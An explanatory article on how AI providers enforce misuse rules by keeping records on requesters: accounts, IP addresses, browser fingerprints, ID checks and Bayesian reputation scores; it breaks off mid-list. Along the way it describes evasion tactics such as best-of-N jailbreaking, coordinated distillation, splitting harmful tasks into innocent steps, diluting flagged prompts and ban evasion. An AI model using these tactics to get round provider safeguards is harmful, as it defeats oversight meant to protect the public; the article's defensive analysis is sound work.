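# Enforcing AI misuse rules through user identity and network signals

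## Why providers keep records on requesters as well as checking each request

AI providers such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, run models on servers that people use over the internet. Both publish rules of use. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists threats, weapons development and attempts to get round the company's safeguards among the uses it may prohibit. A provider can enforce such rules by checking each request as it arrives and refusing the bad ones. It can also keep a record on the requester and treat later requests differently because of earlier ones. The requester is the person or program behind a request, whatever account or address it uses.

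Persistent enforcement means restrictions that continue to apply to a requester after the request that caused them. These restrictions need an identifier, which is anything they can be attached to, such as an account, a network address, a device, a payment card or an identity document.

### How a request reaches the model

The simplest route is an app. Someone signs in to ChatGPT or Claude and types, and the provider knows which account sent the message.

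Developers' programs send requests to a model through an API (application programming interface). Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the organisation to bill. A company that builds a homework helper on a hosted model might have 50,000 pupils behind a single key, and they would all look like one customer to the provider. OpenAI therefore recommends, but does not require, that businesses attach a safety identifier to each request. Businesses make this label by hashing the user's email address or user number, which scrambles it in a way that always gives the same output and is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then distinguish the pupils without learning who they are.

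The third route is through a reseller. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company sells its Fable 5.2 model through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as well as directly. Resellers may do some of the policing. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says AWS may run automated checks for breaches of Amazon's terms or the model maker's. The maker also receives the prompts in some cases, and AWS describes a setting, compulsory for certain models, that lets Amazon share them. Requests can also pass through gateways, which are services that send them on to many different providers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* says its gateway forwards a business's label for an end user to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, even when the request also goes through a cloud company. On these longer routes, a provider depends on what the businesses in between choose to pass along.

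### What a check on one request can do

Providers usually check requests with a classifier, an AI model trained to sort text into acceptable and suspect, which flags the suspect ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system with two stages. All traffic is first screened by a probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the main model already computes while processing text. Anything the probe flags goes to a stronger classifier, which needs more compute and evaluates the request and the answer together. The probe can be oversensitive because its flags only trigger this second check.

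By Anthropic's figures, this works well. In a month of real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. It adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for its predecessor. More than 1,700 hours of deliberate attacks revealed one high-risk vulnerability. Even with classifiers this effective, providers have reason to keep records on requesters, because a single exchange leaves out relevant information.

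Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a harmless-looking prompt. It tells the model that it is an expert data analyst and asks for insights grounded in real data, with the reasoning shown in full. A statistics student could have written it, but Anthropic found variations of prompts like this one arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The senders were training a model of their own on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic's terms forbid them to do. Anthropic has a commercial interest in calling this an attack, but whatever the practice is called, no classifier, however good, could distinguish these senders from the student by examining one copy of the prompt. To distinguish them, a provider needs records of how many copies were sent and who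 sent them.

Fraud can also be split into requests that look innocent one at a time. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, discuss people who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. Asking for a cover letter or help with an interview question is ordinary. Brown and colleagues conclude that a defender has to follow a user's requests over time under a stable account or identifier. Their support is useful because they are academics, and most of the other arguments for record-keeping come from companies that already do it. But reading more of the history isn't enough by itself. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, found that even monitors given the whole transcript were poor at locating the point where misuse split into innocent-looking steps became harmful.

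### Why a refusal settles so little

Refusing a request doesn't stop the requester from rewording it and trying again within seconds, and software can automate the retries. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through.

Suppose, hypothetically, that each forbidden request has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier and that tries are independent, which real ones would not quite be. The chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1% for one try and about 87% for 200. If the provider instead counts flags and cuts the requester off after the fifth, the chance is about 5%. The classifier is equally accurate in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from keeping a record of flagged requests. The improvement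 disappears if the requester can return under a new identity after every fifth try.

Even failed attempts are therefore informative. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes repeated attempts to get past refusals among the signs of misuse that should be monitored. It is a position paper that argues logs are needed but does not measure how much they help.

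A product can use both kinds of check. For some of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI runs an additional safety check, which can delay the answer, when the current request or response looks risky. It may also run this check on every request from an account for a while if the account has recently sent many requests about cybersecurity or biology that automated systems marked as potentially risky. Because this second trigger depends on the requester's history, even a harmless request, such as one for a soup recipe, may be delayed.

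### Keeping the record

Providers need stored data to run checks on a requester. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, which can contain prompts, responses and the classifiers' outputs. Banks, hospitals and law firms often cannot accept this, and some negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider discards their content after responding.

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models and began keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days, saying that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's announcement in August that it would keep offering zero retention. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged a similar problem: the company's existing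 checks for these customers judged each interaction alone, and some serious risks might show only across several. OpenAI planned to leave the content in storage that the customer controls, have automated systems search it for patterns, and receive only the category and severity of any alert.

A month later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar design, with flags going to the customer's own staff. Until it is ready, Anthropic lets eligible businesses use the same models with zero retention after all, which suggests that it considers the gap in coverage tolerable for customers it has vetted. Neither company now argues that checking each interaction and keeping nothing is enough for its strongest models. Both have been working out who holds the text. OpenAI's design also shows that the record a provider acts on can contain much less than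 the conversation behind it.

### The enforcement cycle

Persistent enforcement runs in a cycle with four steps:

1. The provider collects a signal, such as a classifier's flag, a report from another user or a burst of near-identical requests.
2. It updates a record attached to an identifier.
3. It takes an action, which can be anything from a delayed answer to a ban.
4. The requester appeals, stops or returns.

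A requester who returns under a new identifier starts with an empty record unless the provider links the new identifier to the old one. Returning this way after a ban is called ban evasion.

OpenAI's developer documentation says it sorts requests by risk when businesses use GPT-5 through the API. A business whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels gets an error and a warning email. If those requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the business loses access to the model. OpenAI can also block an individual user's safety identifier, and it asks businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, since they could otherwise get a new identifier.

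ChatGPT's automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and trained human reviewers then assess it in context, including any pattern of behaviour over time. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and OpenAI may take steps to detect and stop new ones. According to *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI considers past or repeat violations when choosing a penalty, and reverses the penalty if an appeal succeeds. The same message can therefore get one person a warning and another a ban. A mistaken flag that stays in the record can also make the next penalty harsher.

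### Addresses, sessions and shared connections

Some of what a provider knows about a requester comes from the connection itself. Every request arrives with an IP address, a number the network uses to deliver messages and replies. *Multi-User IP Address Detection* (2021), from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, warns against treating an IP address as one person, because several people can share it. For that reason, Cloudflare compares IP addresses to postal addresses rather than to mobile phone numbers, the comparison people used to make.

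Users share IP addresses because IPv4, the older addressing system, has room for only about 4.3 billion, and there are many more devices than that. Its successor, IPv6, has plenty, but IPv4 remains in wide use. A home router uses network address translation (NAT) to give each device a private address that works only inside the home, and puts its own address on all outgoing traffic. Cloudflare compares NAT to the front desk of an office building, which receives all the mail for one street address and sorts it by recipient. With carrier-grade NAT, an internet provider does the same for its customers, putting hundreds or thousands of them behind one public address.

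Suppose a building has 200 flats, all with the same internet provider, and each flat has a laptop, a phone and a tablet behind a router. Laptops in different flats may well have the same private address, such as 192.168.1.10, because private addresses need to differ only within a home. The internet provider's equipment sends the whole building's traffic out under one public address, say 203.0.113.7. If an AI provider receives 600 requests from that address, it cannot tell from the address alone whether 600 devices sent one request each or one device sent 600. The internet provider can, because its equipment numbers each connection and keeps a table of which number belongs to which flat, but the AI provider does not have that table.

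Other tools separate people from addresses on purpose. A proxy is a server that forwards requests for someone else, so the receiving site gets the proxy's address instead of the sender's. A VPN, or virtual private network, carries a device's traffic through an encrypted link to a server, which forwards it under its own address. Employers use VPNs for security, which can put a whole workforce behind one address. A single person can also use a VPN or a set of proxies to appear at a dozen addresses in an afternoon. An address record can therefore mistakenly merge many people into one or split one person into many.

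A session is a single stretch of use, such as one visit to a website. The site gives it a random session ID and uses that ID to recognise later requests. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests that businesses send a session ID in place of a user label when a visitor has not logged in. A session ID distinguishes two people who share an IP address, but it usually lasts only until the visitor starts a new session.

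### Models that no provider can watch

All of this assumes that requests pass through somebody's servers. A model's weights are the numbers that training produced, and anyone who has them, along with suitable hardware, can run the model. Some developers publish theirs. Once a person has downloaded open weights and runs them at home, no provider receives the requests, so there is nobody to flag them and no account to ban. (A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers is in the same position as any other provider, and can keep records.)

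Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who runs a weaker model without safeguards on a local machine and also has access to a stronger, guarded one. The provider of the stronger model can record only the requests sent to it. Anthropic adds that if a laboratory distils a guarded model and releases the result openly, the copied abilities spread beyond any government's control. Anthropic's bans cannot stop people from using the copy either. How much a provider gains from keeping records on requesters therefore depends on how much better its models are at the task in question than models anyone can download.

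## What can identify a requester: accounts, addresses, devices and documents

Anthropic can collect a name, an email address and a phone number when someone opens a Claude account, and card details if they pay. The browser or app automatically sends more. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists the device type, operating system, internet provider, time zone, IP address and advertising identifiers. It also lists "probabilistic identifiers", which are guesses, based on several signals, that two visits came from the same device. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, found that the 2026 policy still covers advertising and probabilistic identifiers, and location inferred from the IP address.

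Anthropic says it uses personal data partly to prevent fraud and abuse. But outsiders can't tell from a list of the data a company collects which items it relies on when it bans someone, so they can only judge each identifier by how it could be used.

### Merging and splitting

When several people share an identifier, a record of one person's misuse counts against the others. Someone who has several identifiers, or can easily get another, can appear as more than one person.

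Both errors distort a rule such as cutting off a requester after five flags. In the earlier example, where each try had a 1% chance of success, a requester with one account had about a 5% chance of succeeding before being cut off. With ten accounts, the same person gets 50 tries and about a 40% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If 100 people share one identifier and the classifier wrongly flags one in 20 of them in a month, the provider would count about five flags and cut off all 100, although nobody did anything wrong.

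Different people can use the same identifier at different times. If a neighbour receives a flagged household's old IP address the next day, the flag wrongly applies to the neighbour and no longer applies to the household.

### Cookies, accounts, phone numbers and cards

A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in a browser, which sends it back with later requests. A session cookie holds the session ID and often expires when the browser closes. Different people share a session cookie only if they use the same browser, but anyone can get a new one by opening a private window.

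People can abandon an account whenever they want. Many keep one for years because it holds their past conversations, settings and subscription, but someone who opened an account last week for a single job has little reason to keep it and can get a new email address for free. Losing an account therefore hurts ordinary users most. Several people can also appear as one account, as when couples share a login or a business sends its customers' requests through one API account without safety identifiers.

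Phone numbers are harder to get in bulk. A provider can check that a user has a working line by texting a code for them to enter. Most people have one or two numbers and keep them when they change carrier. However, carriers eventually reassign abandoned numbers, so a new customer may inherit a stranger's record. Services that rent out numbers also weaken the check. OpenAI lists phone-only sign-up among its account options. For users who sign up this way, the number replaces an email address instead of adding a second identifier.

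A payment card can help identify a requester because banks verify their customers, but the AI provider sees only the card. One company card can pay for a whole team's accounts, and one person can hold several cards or use a bank that issues virtual card numbers. People who use a free plan may never enter a card.

### How long an IP address stays with one household

Even without carrier-grade NAT, IP addresses pass from customer to customer, because internet providers assign most homes an address for a limited period, called a lease.

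*On the Dynamics of IP Address Allocation and Availability of End-Hosts* (2010) describes two common arrangements, one in which a customer's IP address can change when its lease runs out and another in which it can change when the customer restarts the modem. The paper cites earlier work by Xie and colleagues, who found more than 102 million changing addresses in a month of records from Hotmail, Microsoft's email service. Blocklists rely on the assumption that an address identifies a machine, which the paper calls completely invalid for changing addresses.

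The length of IP address leases varies enormously. *Beyond Counting* (2016) followed the daily activity of IPv4 addresses for four months. Some internet providers let a subscriber keep the same address for a very long time, while others set a maximum of 24 hours. If the lease is very long, a one-week block on an address would affect the same household all week. With a 24-hour lease, the block would stop affecting its target after a day and could affect six other households over the rest of the week.

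*An Empirical Study of the I2P Anonymity Network and its Censorship Resistance* (2018) counted the IP addresses used over three months by computers in I2P, a network for anonymous communication. Of the computers with known addresses, about 63,000 (45%) appeared at one address and more than 76,000 (55%) at two or more. People who run anonymity software aren't typical customers, and some may have changed address by travelling or using a VPN. But computers that joined only briefly had little time to change address, which would inflate the 45%. As a rough guide, a provider could expect about half of home connections to change address within three months.

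These studies are at least eight years old, and address leases may have changed since. Their main lesson probably still holds, because it is about how leases vary between internet providers. An AI provider that sees only an address usually doesn't know what lease applies to it.

Phones are even harder to identify by IP address. A phone's address belongs to its current connection, so it changes when the phone leaves the range of the home Wi-Fi, and mobile carriers commonly use carrier-grade NAT. The three studies do not report how long a phone typically keeps an address, and the figures for home connections would be a poor substitute.

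With IPv6, fewer users share an address, but one user can easily appear under many addresses and so evade blocks on individual ones. An internet provider typically gives each home a prefix, which is the first part of the address, and each device adds its own ending. Many devices change their ending every day or so to protect their owners' privacy, and a standard home network has 2⁶⁴ possible endings, about 18 billion billion. An AI provider that wants a block to last even a day should therefore block the prefix. This treats everyone in a household as one user, which is much better than treating hundreds of households as one, but internet providers can change prefixes too.

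### Browser fingerprints

Websites can read a browser's screen size, language, time zone, installed fonts, graphics hardware and many other attributes. The combination is called a browser fingerprint. The site doesn't have to store anything on the device, so clearing cookies does not remove the fingerprint. *Browser Fingerprinting* (2019), a survey of the research, calls uniqueness one of a fingerprint's most important aspects, because a site can track a device whose fingerprint is unique.

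The share of browsers with a unique fingerprint depends on whose browsers are sampled. In *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (2010), Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that about 84% of some 470,000 browsers on his test page had a unique fingerprint. Visitors to such a page probably care more about privacy than most people and may have unusual set-ups. *Hiding in the Crowd* (2018), by Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry, found that only about 34% of some two million fingerprints from a popular French website were unique. The second figure is the better guide for a mass-market chatbot, and it means that most browsers would share a fingerprint with at least one other.

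Fingerprints also change, for example when the browser updates or the user adjusts a setting. *Guess Who?* (2020) measures how much, using the similarity between two fingerprints *f* and *g*:

sim(*f*, *g*) = (1/*n*) × Σ δ(*f*[ω], *g*[ω])

Here *n* is the number of attributes, and δ is 1 if the two fingerprints have the same value for attribute ω and 0 if they differ. The sum runs over all the attributes, so the result is the share that match. To measure stability, the researchers average this share over pairs of consecutive fingerprints from the same browser, grouped by the time between them. *A Large-scale Empirical Analysis of Browser Fingerprints Properties for Web Authentication* (2020) uses the same approach.

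Suppose a site records 20 attributes of a browser and an update changes one. The similarity between the old and new lists is 0.95, and a person comparing them would guess that they came from the same browser. A provider that had stored only a hash of the whole fingerprint would see two unrelated values, because changing any part of the input changes the hash completely.

According to the survey, 45.52% of fingerprints had changed at least once after a single day, although some devices went several weeks without any change. FP-Stalker, an algorithm that tolerates such changes, tracked a device for 51.8 days on average when it received a new fingerprint every three days. It followed 26% of devices for more than 100 days.

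Looser matching is more likely to confuse two people's devices. This risk is greater for enforcement than for logging in, the use that the two 2020 studies examine, because a login check compares a browser with one account's record, while a provider trying to catch banned people has to compare each newcomer with every banned fingerprint. As a hypothetical example, if two unrelated browsers match by mistake once in a million independent comparisons, and the provider has 100,000 banned fingerprints on file, about 10% of innocent newcomers would match at least one. A fingerprint is therefore more useful as a reason to look closer than as grounds for a ban. People can also get a new fingerprint by switching browsers or devices.

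### The identifiers compared

The table below also includes government documents and hardware security keys. A hardware key is a small physical device that proves it is present when someone signs in. The ratings in the last two columns are rough estimates.

| Identifier | How long it usually stays with one person | Merging: do several people share it? | Splitting: can one person easily get more? |
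|---|---|---|---|
| Session cookie | One visit, or until cleared | Rarely, except on a shared browser | Very easily, within seconds |
| Account and email | As long as the owner wants, often years | Sometimes; a business API account can cover thousands | Easily, since email addresses are free |
| Phone number | Years | Rarely, though carriers reassign numbers | With some cost or effort |
| Payment card | A few years | Sometimes, in families and companies | With some effort; free users may have none on file |
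| IPv4 address | From a day to many months at home; less on a phone | Often, sometimes by the hundreds | Easily, by changing connection or using a VPN |
| IPv6 prefix | Depends on the internet provider | Usually one household | Easily, by changing connection or using a VPN |
| Browser fingerprint | About seven weeks on average with FP-Stalker | Often, among similar devices | Easily, with another browser or device |
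| Hardware security key | The life of the key | Only if people pass it around | By buying another |
| Government document with selfie | Years, and a face lasts longer | Very rarely | With difficulty; usually needs a forgery or a helper |

The identifiers that are hardest to replace also demand the most from honest users, so providers have no obvious best choice. Combining several weak identifiers makes it harder for a banned person to return as a new user, because they have to change all of them. But if a match on any one identifier is enough for a ban, combining them can also lead a provider to mistake more strangers for the same person, such as two people who share an office network.

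Records can also outlast most of these identifiers. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps a consumer chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as breaking the rules, and keeps the safety classification scores for up to seven years. A seven-year-old score may still describe the same account holder, but it would be almost useless for judging whoever now has the IP address that person used.

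### Identity checks at Anthropic

By April 2026 Anthropic had published instructions for users it asked to prove their identity. Its new privacy policy, which took effect on July 8, added a category called Verification Data, according to ConductAtlas's comparison with the January version. This data can include an image of an identity document, details such as the ID number and date of birth, a photo or video of the user, the result of the check, and a facial geometry template. The template is a set of measurements that software can use to compare a selfie with the photo on the document. The July changes apply only to the Free, Pro and Max consumer plans, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

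Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists three occasions for an identity check: when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", and for other safety or compliance reasons. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said in June that the checks were for a small group of people whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and would give them a way to appeal. CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users* notes that the company does not specify what will trigger a check. The spokesperson may well have described the June practice accurately, but Anthropic's own wording permits much wider use.

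The user needs an original, physical photo ID, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and a phone with a camera in case a live selfie is required. Anthropic rejects expired documents, photocopies, screenshots, digital licences and student cards. It now also checks some organisations, which must give their legal name, address and registration number.

Persona, an identity-checking company in San Francisco, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them in Persona's system, for instance to review an appeal, but says it does not copy them to its own. A user who fails a check can retake the photo or try another document, and can fill in a help form after running out of attempts. A user who passes can still be banned. Earlier versions of the page, compared in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, listed possible reasons for a ban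 after verification: repeated policy violations, breaches of the terms of service, being under 18, and opening an account from an unsupported location.

Anthropic does not explain on its page whether it compares each new document with those of people it has banned. This matters for splitting because, without that comparison, a banned person could use the same passport to verify a second account.

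Documents can also establish facts that no other identifier in the table can, such as nationality. An IP address suggests only where a connection is. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign users from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that Anthropic had no immediate way to verify users' identities, so it withdrew both models altogether. The company said its new verification policy was unrelated to those models.

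### Identity checks at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations that use its API to verify their identity to access some advanced models. Each identity document could then verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). To deter people from splitting activity across accounts, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now limits each person to verifying one account or organisation, and further attempts may lead to blocked access.

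OpenAI may ask for business verification, identity verification or both. A business may have to supply its legal name, address, registration or tax number and official documents, which OpenAI may compare with public records. An individual needs a physical government-issued document and, if OpenAI asks, a selfie. Staff cannot override or explain a failed result, but some users can try again or appeal. An organisation that fails keeps its existing access. OpenAI also occasionally asks ordinary users for a government ID and makes no exceptions, according to its page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

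The strictest checks apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme that gives people who do authorised cybersecurity work models that refuse fewer security requests. An individual applying for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, needs a paid plan, a hardware security key and an identity check run by Persona. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that OpenAI considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

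Someone could pass an identity check with a passport and then sell the account password to a stranger. To make this harder, OpenAI requires a hardware key whose secret code cannot leave the device, so nobody can copy it or back it up elsewhere. When the user registers the key, it sends signed information about its model, which lets OpenAI confirm that it is a suitable physical key and not software imitating one. The key doesn't prove who is holding it, but it makes it harder for several people in different places to share an account.

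The higher tier, Daybreak Red, is open only to organisations, with a few exceptions. According to OpenAI's overview of the programme, an approved organisation using the GPT-6 Cyber model through the API must also send its requests from an IP address on an agreed list. Someone who switches to a new address can escape a blocklist, but will be locked out by a list of permitted addresses. The organisation still has to keep outsiders off its network.

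Legitimate users sometimes fail identity verification. A developer described one case in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Requesting Staff Assistance*, after submitting a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese for an account with an English name. The system reported a mismatch and did not let the developer try again with a passport. Another user, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, passed Persona's check but did not get access. Support replied that it could not override or explain the result and that the programme did not then allow retries or appeals, though some applicants can now try again. Two complaints are not enough to establish how common such failures are, but OpenAI has also acknowledged a technical fault in its own verification process, which led it to remove access from some Daybreak Blue accounts and tell their owners to reapply.

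In its Japanese application form for organisations, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, OpenAI says it does not expect these identity checks to prevent all misuse, but does expect them to reduce the risk considerably alongside its other safeguards. That seems about right. An identity check can establish that a real person applied and can make a second application harder, but it can't show what the person intends to do, and a willing accomplice can take the check on someone else's behalf.

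### The privacy objection

The main objection to identity checks is that the harm from a leak could last for life. The State of AI notes that people can't reset their facial geometry as they would a password. An identity check also links a legal name to an account that may contain questions about illness, debt or a marriage, which the user might never have asked under that name.

Some critics distrust Persona in particular. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that Discord, a chat service, chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but reversed the decision after users objected to Persona's ties to Peter Thiel, whose venture firm has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. The article also describes a security incident in which roughly 2,500 Persona files were accessible on a US government-authorised server, though their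 full scope and sensitivity remain unclear. The incident is a stronger reason for concern than the investor, because it bears on whether Persona can keep data safe.

Collecting face templates also creates legal duties. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* cites the European Union's data protection law, which sets stricter requirements for biometric data than for ordinary personal data. In Illinois, companies that collect facial geometry without proper consent face penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Facebook settled a class action under the Illinois law for $650 million in 2021.

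TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that when Anthropic's checks first appeared, some users worried that the company would store their data and use it for other purposes. Anthropic says it does not train models on identity data, asks for the minimum it needs, and does not share the data for marketing. It also says that its contracts restrict what Persona and other fraud-prevention partners may do, that the data is encrypted, and that few users will face a check. Anthropic may still share the data in response to valid legal demands, so a court could obtain the link between a name and an account.

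These promises mostly cover how the companies use the data. They do less to reduce the risk from leaks, which depends heavily on how long the images are kept. Roblox, a gaming company that also uses Persona, says it deletes users' images immediately after processing, while Anthropic's privacy policy gives no retention period for documents, selfies or face templates. In the April and June versions of its verification page, Anthropic promised that Persona would delete the data within limits Anthropic had set, but the current version omits that sentence. Publishing the limits would let users judge the risk before they submit a passport.

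## How past requests are turned into a reputation score

A reputation score is a running estimate of how likely a requester is to be misusing the model, based on their past requests. The crudest version counts the flags on those requests. A better one uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

### The basic calculation

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds. If one user in 10,000 is misusing a model, the odds that a randomly chosen user is a misuser are 1 to 9,999. Each flag multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a misuser's prompt triggers the classifier divided by the chance that an innocent person's prompt does. Suppose a hypothetical classifier flags 90% of bad prompts and 1% of good ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, so after *k* flags:

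odds of misuse = (1 / 9,999) × 90ᵏ

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability. One flag gives about 0.9%, two give about 45% and three give about 99%. A user with a single flag is therefore still very unlikely to be a misuser, even when the classifier is good, because innocent users vastly outnumber misusers.

The probability that a flagged user is a misuser also depends on the share of all users who are misusers, which a provider can only estimate. If that share is one in a million, three flags give a probability of about 42% instead of 99%.

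So far, a flag from last year counts as much as one from this morning. To make old flags fade, a provider can raise each likelihood ratio to a power that shrinks with age:

odds of misuse = (1 / 9,999) × 90^(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ), where *d*ᵢ = 2^(−*a*ᵢ/*h*)

Here *a*ᵢ is the age of flag *i* in days, and *h* is the half-life, the time it takes a flag to lose half its weight. With a half-life of 30 days, a flag multiplies the odds by 90 when it is new, by about 9.5 after 30 days and by about 3 after 60. Someone who gets three flags today has a score of 99%. With no further flags, the score falls to about 8% after 30 days and 0.3% after 60.

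A flag's weight decays over time because the provider wants to know what a requester is doing now. A flag from last year is still evidence of what happened then, but the person may have stopped since, or someone else may be using the account.

### Why heavy users look guilty

The 99% figure assumes that the provider checked exactly three prompts and the classifier flagged all of them. Most people who collect three flags will have sent far more than three prompts. An innocent user who sends 200 prompts can expect two false flags, and has about a 32% chance of getting three or more.

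If a service had a million users who each sent 200 prompts, and only 100 of them were misusers, about 323,000 innocent people would reach three flags. Even if all 100 misusers did too, only about one in 3,200 people with a "99%" score would be a misuser.

A more accurate classifier would reduce the problem. Anthropic's two-stage system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. At that rate, only about 150 innocent users in the million would reach three flags, though they would still outnumber the misusers.

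The mistake is ignoring the unflagged prompts, which are evidence of innocence. To count them properly, a provider has to guess what share of a misuser's prompts are bad, because misusers also send harmless ones, such as requests for recipes or help with spreadsheets. In the example, a bad prompt has a 10% chance of escaping a flag and a good one has a 99% chance. Multiplying the odds that the user is a misuser by 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.1, for each unflagged prompt would overcorrect, because it assumes that misusers send only bad prompts.

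If that share is 10%, the classifier flags 9.9% of a misuser's prompts (90% of the bad ones and 1% of the rest). Each flag multiplies the odds by 9.9, and each unflagged prompt by 0.91. The table below gives the probability of misuse after three flags under different guesses.

| Share of a misuser's prompts that are bad | Three flags in 3 prompts | Three flags in 10 prompts | Three flags in 200 prompts |
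|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 0.0008% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 9% | 5% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.01% |

The last entry in the bottom row, 0.01%, is the same one-in-10,000 figure the calculation started with. If misusers hide each bad prompt among 99 harmless ones, the provider learns almost nothing from three flags in 200 prompts. Researchers call this tactic dilution, and it is a serious problem for any score based on counting.

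### Repeated flags for the same reason

The calculation also counts each flag as independent evidence, although a virologist may trip the same filter every day for the same innocent reason. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* acknowledges that filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons can occasionally block legitimate requests. These mistakes probably affect microbiologists more than people whose work has nothing to do with biology.

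In the example, the average false-flag rate would still be 1% if 98% of innocent users never got a flag and the other 2% got one on half their prompts. The first flag would still multiply the odds by 90. Each additional flag would multiply them by only 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, because the people still in question would be misusers and innocent specialists, who both get flagged a lot. Three flags in three prompts would then give a probability of about 3% that the user is a misuser, down from 99%.

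Some evidence suggests that false alarms are this uneven. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) tested detectors on 14 scenarios of routine innocent work and 14 of innocent work that resembled an attack. A Claude model that judged each session separately raised a false alarm in three of the routine scenarios and nine of the attack-like ones. The difference is large, although the samples are small.

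A provider could limit the harm to legitimate specialists by counting repeated flags on one subject as a single flag, or by comparing requesters with others in the same line of work. But these changes would also help misusers who stick to one subject or pose as specialists. Having a person read the flagged prompts is slower but probably better, because a reviewer can often tell a vaccine researcher's questions from a poisoner's.

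### A score Microsoft offers to businesses

AI companies publish little about how they score users. One of the more detailed public accounts comes from Microsoft, which offers a per-user score to businesses that run OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service. A business attaches a random label to each user's requests, much like a safety identifier. Microsoft then lists the users who show a pattern of abuse and gives each an abuse score from 0 to 1.

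The list also includes the score's recent trend, and the number and share of the user's requests that were abusive, both in total and for each type of harm. The share helps protect heavy users, whose raw counts will be high. The breakdown by type could help a business notice when all of a user's flags concern one subject.

*Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) describes a system that combines the results of several classifiers, including small machine-learning models and prompted language models, in a weighted sum. The system then treats either all users above a threshold or the *N* users with the highest scores as abusive.

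Qiyang does not give the weights. A weighted sum is not a probability, so a score of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance of misuse. The top-*N* method always produces *N* names, however well everyone behaved. That is fine for deciding whom to review first but would be a bad basis for automatic blocking. Microsoft advises businesses to check the scores against other information before they slow down or suspend anyone.

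Microsoft separately scores the businesses themselves. Its system considers how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether the trend is rising and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Microsoft gives repeated jailbreak attempts (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) as a sign of intent. This is a sensible signal to add, because even a virologist who often needs to mention viruses has few reasons to keep trying to disable a safety filter.

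A language model usually reviews the flagged material before Microsoft acts, and staff may also review it when the automated result is too uncertain. Some customers with very sensitive data are allowed to opt out of human review, but Microsoft warns that its detection may then be less accurate.

### Keeping the most suspicious prompts

A single number doesn't record what the prompts were about. Three slightly odd-looking requests might form an obvious plan or be unrelated, but their scores would add up to the same total either way. Brown and colleagues tested a design that keeps some of the prompt text so that a model can consider it together.

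The first test measured how well a classifier judges individual prompts, using AUC. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, a small safety classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts, but only 0.60 on prompts that each asked for one innocent-looking piece of a harmful task. Training it on examples of this second kind of prompt raised its AUC on them to 0.76.

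The obvious next step is to show the classifier a user's most recent prompts. This worked when about half of a misuser's prompts were harmful, but a misuser can defeat it by sending enough harmless prompts to push the harmful ones out of the window. Brown and colleagues therefore select prompts by how suspicious they are instead of how recent:

1. A classifier gives each prompt a harmfulness score.
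2. The provider stores each user's highest-scoring prompts, up to 30 of them, in a buffer.
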